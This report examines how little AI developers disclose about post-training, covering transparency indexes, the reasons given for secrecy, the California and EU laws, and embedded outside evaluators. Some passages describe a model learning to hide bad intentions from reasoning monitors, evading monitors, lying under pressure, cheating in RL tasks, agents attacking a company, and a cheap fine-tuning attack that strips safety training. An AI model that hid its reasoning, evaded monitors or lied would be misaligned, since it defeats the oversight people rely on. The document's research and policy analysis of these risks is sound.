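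| Item | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Not public | Not public | Public | Public |
| Prompts and responses | Types of source, and three of the models that wrote synthetic data | Types of source | Number of questions by subject | Full datasets |
| Preference data and guidelines | – | Mentions that crowd workers choose between answers | Described in the paper | Full datasets, built largely with AI models |
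| Reward models or checkers | – | – | Described in the paper | Described, with code |
| Order of stages | Mentions reinforcement learning | Mentions "post-training and fine-tuning" | Full order | Full order |
| Compute | – | – | Steps, batch size and attempts per question | Chip-hours, including experiments |
| Results by stage | Finished model against earlier models | Mostly the finished model | R1-Zero, three intermediate versions and the finished model | After each main stage |

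The OpenAI and Anthropic documents date from September 2026, and both companies have released newer models since. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the training summary for Anthropic's newer models and earlier ones.

OpenAI's training section for Astra has two main paragraphs. The first mentions "diverse datasets" and a filter that reduces personal information. The second says that reinforcement learning teaches the model to reason before it answers, try different strategies and recognise its mistakes. It doesn't specify the algorithm, the rewards or the number of examples. By contrast, the 2022 InstructGPT paper gave the number of prompts in each stage, the strength of the KL penalty and the compute used.

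The section on data has also become shorter. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, still listed the public internet, outside partners, users, and human trainers and researchers as sources. Astra's card leaves out this list, but the EU form describes the data sources in more detail. According to the form, OpenAI used conversations from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings, and hired experienced professionals to create examples of real work. It also used synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and other unnamed models, some from other companies. Astra's training therefore probably involved some distillation, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much.

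The form does not separate pretraining data from post-training data. It gives the amount of text only as a range, and the top range is "more than 10 trillion tokens". Olmo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, less than half a per cent of 10 trillion, so a developer could double a post-training set of that size without visibly changing the form. The dates offer one clue, since OpenAI's crawler collected web pages only until about May 2026 and the newest training data is from as late as August 6, four weeks before the release. The later data probably came from other sources, and much of it may have been for post-training.

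Anthropic's card is more than 200 pages long but describes post-training in a single sentence, which says that the aim was an assistant with the values in Claude's constitution. A separate paragraph mentions workers who choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to make the model misbehave, but it doesn't give the number of comparisons or the workers' instructions. The card does include a review of training data that covers cheating and lying in reinforcement learning tasks. *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the earlier Claude Mythos 5, listed the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

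Google was late to publish the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that the delay led British lawmakers to question Google about its public commitments to release them.

Comparisons with earlier models don't isolate the effect of post-training either. In one of OpenAI's tests, robustness to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other outside content rose from 96.23% for an earlier model to 99.79% for Astra, so the failure rate fell by a factor of about 18. This is probably mainly because OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker. But according to the EU form, Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so its pretraining had changed too.

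Anthropic could make better comparisons, because it saves versions of the model at various points in training. The card's results come from the final versions unless it says otherwise. Some outside evaluators can test the model with and without its harmlessness training, which shows the effect of that training much more directly, but other researchers don't have that access.

Olmo 3 is the only one of the four that an outsider could reproduce from published material. But repeating just the final training runs for both model sizes would take about 1.5 million chip-hours, or $3 million at $2 per chip-hour.

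### Aims without a recipe

OpenAI and Anthropic publish long statements of how their models should behave, called the Model Spec and Claude's constitution respectively. Outsiders can judge the finished models against these statements. For instance, Anthropic reports in its card that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models and more often follows instructions to state things it knows to be false. Readers can recognise this as a failure because honesty is a central value in the constitution, but neither the constitution nor the card shows which part of the training caused it.

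Developers can pursue the same aim with different training data and get very different models. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, examples of good behaviour worked far better when the responses also reasoned about ethics. The datasets with and without this reasoning both fit the same constitution, so a reader who had only the constitution could not have predicted the difference.

Developers can also use a constitution to make training data. Anthropic, for example, has trained models on documents about its constitution. Publishing the constitution then reveals part of the material, but not how many documents the developer made from it or at what stage of training it used them.

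### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), the third and latest edition, scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, of which 34 concern the resources for building a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its use. Seven companies submitted reports, and the team compiled reports on the other six with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then respond, which raised their scores by an average of almost 10 points.

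The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.69 before rounding down). This overstates the decline, because the test changed. Only 9 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. The set of companies also changed. The four newcomers were DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14), and without them the 2025 average would have been about 49.

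Still, other evidence suggests that companies became less open. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, but only 30% did in 2025. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history. According to Stanford HAI, it was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give outside parties such as auditors access to the data. The next two companies, Writer and AI21 Labs, also sell mainly to businesses. Five of the most important developers (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) ranked in the middle.

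The index has no separate score for post-training. The table sorts the relevant indicators by the stage of training they mainly concern.

| Stage | Subjects of the indicators |
|---|---|
| Mainly pretraining | Public datasets, web crawling, licensed data, amount of data, languages, subject areas |
| Both | Data from users, AI-generated data, compute, training code, training stages and objectives, models from which the model derives |
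| Mainly post-training | New data from human workers, those workers' instructions and conditions, abilities that post-training aimed to improve, safety measures added in post-training |

Only five of the 100 indicator definitions mention post-training by name. One covers which abilities the developer tried to improve. The other four cover what the safety measures are, which risks they address, how well they work, and whether outsiders can repeat the tests. No indicator is devoted to reward models, checkers or results after each stage.

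Developers score low on disclosing the resources that go into a model, with an average of 9.2 out of 34 points. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got at most 3 points each, and Mistral and Midjourney got none. This part of the index covers web data, licensed data, data from human workers, AI-generated data and the stages of training, so these five companies can't have disclosed much about their data for either pretraining or post-training.

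Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself. One indicator in that group covers which models a model derives from, including any teacher used for distillation. OpenAI's EU form for Astra discloses more on this point than the company did in 2025, naming three GPT models that produced training data.

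A company can get a high total score without explaining its post-training well. DeepSeek scored lower than OpenAI and Anthropic, although it has published far more about how it trained R1 than they have about how they trained their models. Most of the indicators concern other subjects, such as usage policies and whistleblower protection, and all of them count equally, so an organisation chart is worth as much as a dataset that outsiders could replicate. A company can sometimes get the point for an indicator by explaining that a contract prevents disclosure. The index covers only companies, so it leaves out Ai2, a non-profit that publishes more about post-training than any of the large developers.

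### How secrecy limits the evidence

Researchers can run controlled experiments only on models whose weights they have. Most of the experiments on post-training therefore used open models with 1 to 32 billion weights, many of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. The main exception is DeepSeek's work on R1, which has 671 billion weights. Claims about how post-training works in the largest closed models are mostly inferences from experiments on these smaller models.

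One fairly safe inference is that newer closed models did not learn most of their facts in post-training. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's exam scores, and open models also gain little on knowledge tests from post-training.

The claim that reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities reliable is much less certain. Yue and colleagues tested it mainly on models with 7 to 32 billion weights, mostly after short training on a narrow range of tasks. The largest developers may use far more reinforcement learning on far more varied tasks, and the ProRL experiments suggest that this can change the result. Outsiders can't repeat the pass@k test on Astra or Mythos 5.1 because it requires many samples from both the base model and the trained one, and OpenAI and Anthropic sell access only to the finished models.

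Model size can also reverse the effect of post-training. In Anthropic's early experiments, RLHF lowered the test scores of small models and raised those of larger ones, so testing only the small models would have led to the wrong conclusion about the larger ones.

Estimates of how much post-training contributes have the same problem. For example, Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet depends on the assumption that the model used the same base model as its predecessor. If Anthropic used a new base model, part of the gain came from pretraining.

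Public weights solve only part of the disclosure problem. Alibaba had not published the pretraining text for its Qwen models, so researchers who suspected that the models had memorised test problems could not search the text for them. They had to check indirectly, by having a model complete the problems. Wan and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far their training data overlapped with their tests, so the same doubt applies to many published scores.

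Olmo 3's data is public, so researchers can run this search, but even its data depends on less open models. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated much of the reasoning in its instruction data, and GPT-4.1 helped to select its preference pairs. Nobody outside those companies can trace which texts, labels and rewards were used to train the three models to generate or judge these examples. Researchers therefore can't tell exactly how much of Olmo 3's improvement came from its own pretraining text and how much came from other developers' data. To measure that, they would need a comparable model whose post-training examples were generated and selected only by models with public training data.

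## Why do developers withhold the details, and do their reasons hold up?

OpenAI's GPT-4 report of March 2023 left out the training method and how the dataset was built, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge at the time that competition was the more important reason, though he expected that to change.

When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the model's reasoning and hid the full text. It cited user experience, competitive advantage and monitoring among its reasons. A developer can monitor a model by reading its reasoning for bad intentions, but this may stop working if post-training rewards reasoning that looks acceptable, because the model can then learn to leave the bad intentions out. OpenAI therefore wanted to avoid training the reasoning to follow its content rules, but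 it also didn't want to show users reasoning without that training.

Anthropic gave similar reasons in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), writing that some information relevant to safety could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information".

Besides the motives developers state, outsiders infer others, such as fear of lawsuits and lack of interest. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest companies want to avoid a very low transparency ranking but have little to gain from a high one. If so, a company may withhold a detail with no commercial value because nobody rewards it for the work of publishing. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher, which fits this explanation, although companies that are already more open may also be more willing to write a report.

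### What a rival could save

There is good numerical evidence for the competition argument. Most of the computing time for Olmo 3, worth about $13.7 million, went into experiments and failed runs. A rival with the full recipe and the data could skip much of that. Even with perfect pretraining instructions, the rival would still have to pay for a very expensive final run, whereas the final post-training run is often cheap.

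But a recipe is less useful to a developer with a weaker base model. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, weak base models scored far lower than strong ones after training on the same solutions. A leading company's recipe would therefore help its closest rivals most, which is a good commercial reason to keep it secret.

DeepSeek is the best counterexample. It published GRPO and the order of R1's training stages, though not the training data. Other developers adopted the algorithm, and DeepSeek went on to release stronger models. IBM disclosed more about its data, and Stanford HAI takes the large differences between companies as a sign that transparency depends mainly on each company's priorities rather than on pressures they all face. These examples show that a company can publish a lot and stay in business, but not that a market leader such as OpenAI or Anthropic could do so and keep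 its lead. DeepSeek was a challenger with a reputation to build, and IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may value documentation more than the highest benchmark score.

The argument also justifies withholding some details much better than others. A tested mixture of training tasks could save a rival months of work, but it's hard to see how a rival would profit from knowing what the labellers earned or how many test questions appeared in the training data.

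More recently, Anthropic has used a version of the argument in which competition and safety are hard to separate. In autumn 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) cites a similar statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who called the redacted material commercially sensitive and said that rivals could learn from it how to speed up their own work.

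For anyone who thinks AI is advancing dangerously fast, as Anthropic's chief executive argued in September, keeping such details from rivals is a safety measure. A company would also withhold them to protect its profits, so the redactions don't show which motive matters more. Anthropic has described how it trains Claude to behave well, down to the number of tokens, but has said far less about how it trains Claude to be capable. A company might publish this way whether it cared only about safety or only about its lead.

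### Copying from the outputs

A rival can also train its own model on another model's answers, which is called distillation, without knowing how that model was trained. In January 2025 OpenAI told the Financial Times it had evidence that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of use forbid. In the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that web pages in their pretraining data contained answers from OpenAI's models, but wrote that they had not deliberately added any.

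Anthropic made a more specific accusation in February 2026, when it said three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek to a US congressional committee the same month. Anthropic's figures come from its own account records, so outsiders can't check who controlled the accounts or what they did with the answers.

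Even the smallest of those numbers, 150,000 exchanges, is a lot of training data. Not every exchange would be a useful solution, but the s1 model needed only 1,000 worked solutions from a Google model to do well at competition maths. So developers have good reason to hide a model's full reasoning and to look for accounts that collect answers in bulk.

This reason doesn't apply to most of what they withhold. Someone can copy a model's outputs without knowing which reinforcement learning algorithm was used, so keeping its name secret doesn't stop them. Publishing the labellers' guidelines or the number of preference pairs wouldn't make copying noticeably easier either. The accused companies also aren't the only ones that train on output from other developers' models. OpenAI's own EU form for GPT-6 Astra mentions synthetic data from other companies' models, though OpenAI may have had permission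 to use it.

### Contracts and lawsuits

Developers license text and hire outside firms to recruit experts who write and grade answers. These contracts can include secrecy clauses, but few of the contracts are public, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the supplier or the developer asked for the clause. A developer that wants secrecy can propose a clause itself and then cite it as an obligation. A clause that protects only a supplier's name or prices would leave the developer free to describe its own grading instructions and the kinds of tasks it bought.

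Secrecy about data labeling can hurt the workers who do it. In January 2023 Time reported that workers in Kenya were earning less than $2 an hour to label violent and sexual text for OpenAI through the contractor Sama. The public learned about their pay from journalists rather than from OpenAI. OpenAI could have published the workers' pay and conditions without revealing anything about how to build a model.

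The fear of lawsuits is mostly an inference by outsiders, because a company that cited it would be admitting that its data might be a legal problem. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and a detailed list of sources would help other rights holders find out whether a developer had used their work. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to say little, but that doesn't give the public a reason to accept their silence, since some of the claims may be valid.

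The risk is also smaller for much of the data specific to post-training. A developer that pays people to write demonstrations normally gets the rights to them. Publishing user conversations could expose private information, but a developer could still report how many it used and how it removed personal details, which would help researchers.

### Helping people remove safeguards

The evidence suggests that attackers can strip a model of its safety training without knowing how it was trained, which weakens the safety argument for secrecy. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10 harmful examples through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, without access to OpenAI's recipe. This cost less than $0.20 and made the model comply with a wide range of harmful requests. The attack depended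 on being allowed to train the model, so controlling access to fine-tuning and to the weights probably protects safeguards much better than keeping the recipe secret.

Secrecy makes more sense for the systems that monitor a model for bad behaviour, because a model or user with exact details of what triggers a monitor could try to evade it. METR (2026) provides some independent support for redaction. It compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 and judged that disclosing five of the redacted passages would have significant downsides and little value to the public.

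### What the law requires

Two laws require developers to publish information about post-training data, and neither requires much detail.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, the presence of copyrighted or personal material, and any use of synthetic data. The law's definition of training includes fine-tuning, so demonstrations and preference pairs count. The law probably doesn't cover the programs that check answers in RLVR, because they aren't datasets, and it doesn't require developers to describe their reward models or the order of the training stages.

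xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law on December 29, 2025. It argued that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The judge accepted that details about datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its own were. This was an early ruling, not a final judgment on the law. It does suggest that the competition argument needs more than a general statement when a developer has to defend it in court.

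The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The template covers every stage of training, including alignment and fine-tuning, but it requires the most detail about scraped websites, for which developers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of text collected. Developers can describe other sources in general terms, and they report all the stages together in one summary. As a result, readers can't tell from OpenAI's form how much of Astra's data was for post-training.

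The EU's AI Act requires developers to keep technical documentation on how they trained a model, including the main design choices, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act doesn't require them to make this documentation public.

| Law | Post-training data | Training methods |
|---|---|---|
| California AB 2013 | Public summary | Only the cleaning and processing of data |
| EU AI Act, public summary | Public, but combined with pretraining data | Only the processing of data |
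| EU AI Act, technical documentation | To regulators on request | To regulators on request |
| California SB 53 | Not required | Not required |
| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Not required |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, address catastrophic risks by requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, counting the operations used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Post-training can therefore bring a developer under the law, but the developer doesn't have to disclose how it was done. SB 53 also lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish if they describe and justify the redactions and keep the original for five years.

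### Letting evaluators see what the public can't

If a detail is too sensitive to publish, a developer can still show it to an independent evaluator, who then reports their conclusions to the public. Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught problems like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face, because they arose much earlier in development. Evaluators need to see the training itself to find out whether it rewarded bad behaviour.

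On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access to internal tools similar to the access its own risk assessment teams have. Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require redactions in categories defined in advance. Сизов (2026), in a Ukrainian news report, gives customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the weak point is that Anthropic itself decides whether something falls into one of the categories.

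METR's November assessment shows how useful confidential access can be. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version was less certain, and readers of the public report alone could not have known how close the estimate was to 2. As Brinsa describes it, the central estimate was just below 2, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

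METR also reached a conclusion of its own that readers can't properly check. Most of its team thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence was internal training metrics, and much of what persuaded the team is redacted. METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal. McCandlish also accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

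Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this assessment, so the rules were looser than the ones announced in October. The heavy redactions show how much the company removes under those looser rules, so we can't conclude from them that the new categories have failed.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced assessments by four outside groups. Some of them will see a good deal of post-training. Under the terms quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, METR is to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to saved versions of the model and to its attempts at the training tasks. Apollo Research will get selected training data and records of changes to training, and will check whether training gave the model an incentive to work against its developers.

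Apollo has to accept redactions of confidential information, but OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain these limits on publication as essential to the deal.

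Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's tests of how well post-training has aligned its models. Its staff can read the models' raw reasoning, which OpenAI hides from ordinary users, so the worry about showing that text to customers has not prevented expert review. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the lab takes no payment from OpenAI, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. But Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so only the committee would be told of a problem in one of those models.

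Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and critics agree. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem free to talk to employees, who could tell outsiders what to look for. Apollo can talk freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

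Giving more people access also creates more ways for information to leak. METR (2026) restricts which software can run on its computers and which staff can see which transcripts. Attackers still stole one of its access keys earlier this year and later probed its public systems. The key was for models that were already public, and METR says on its *Updates* page that it believes no sensitive information was accessed.

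These arrangements depend on the companies' consent. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. An evaluator that needs a company's permission has a reason to stay on good terms with that company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier exercise in which the companies also approved which non-public facts METR could publish. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

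Confidential access is a reasonable answer to the claim that training details would help rivals or attackers, and it works best for questions about safety. It does much less for scientists who want to know what post-training contributes. With saved versions of a model from before and after reinforcement learning, an evaluator could run the pass@k comparison that outsiders can't run on the largest closed models. None of the announced assessments includes this comparison, a search of the training data for test questions, or a review of how the companies treat the people who write and grade the answers. A company could publish the results of all three without revealing its training methods.
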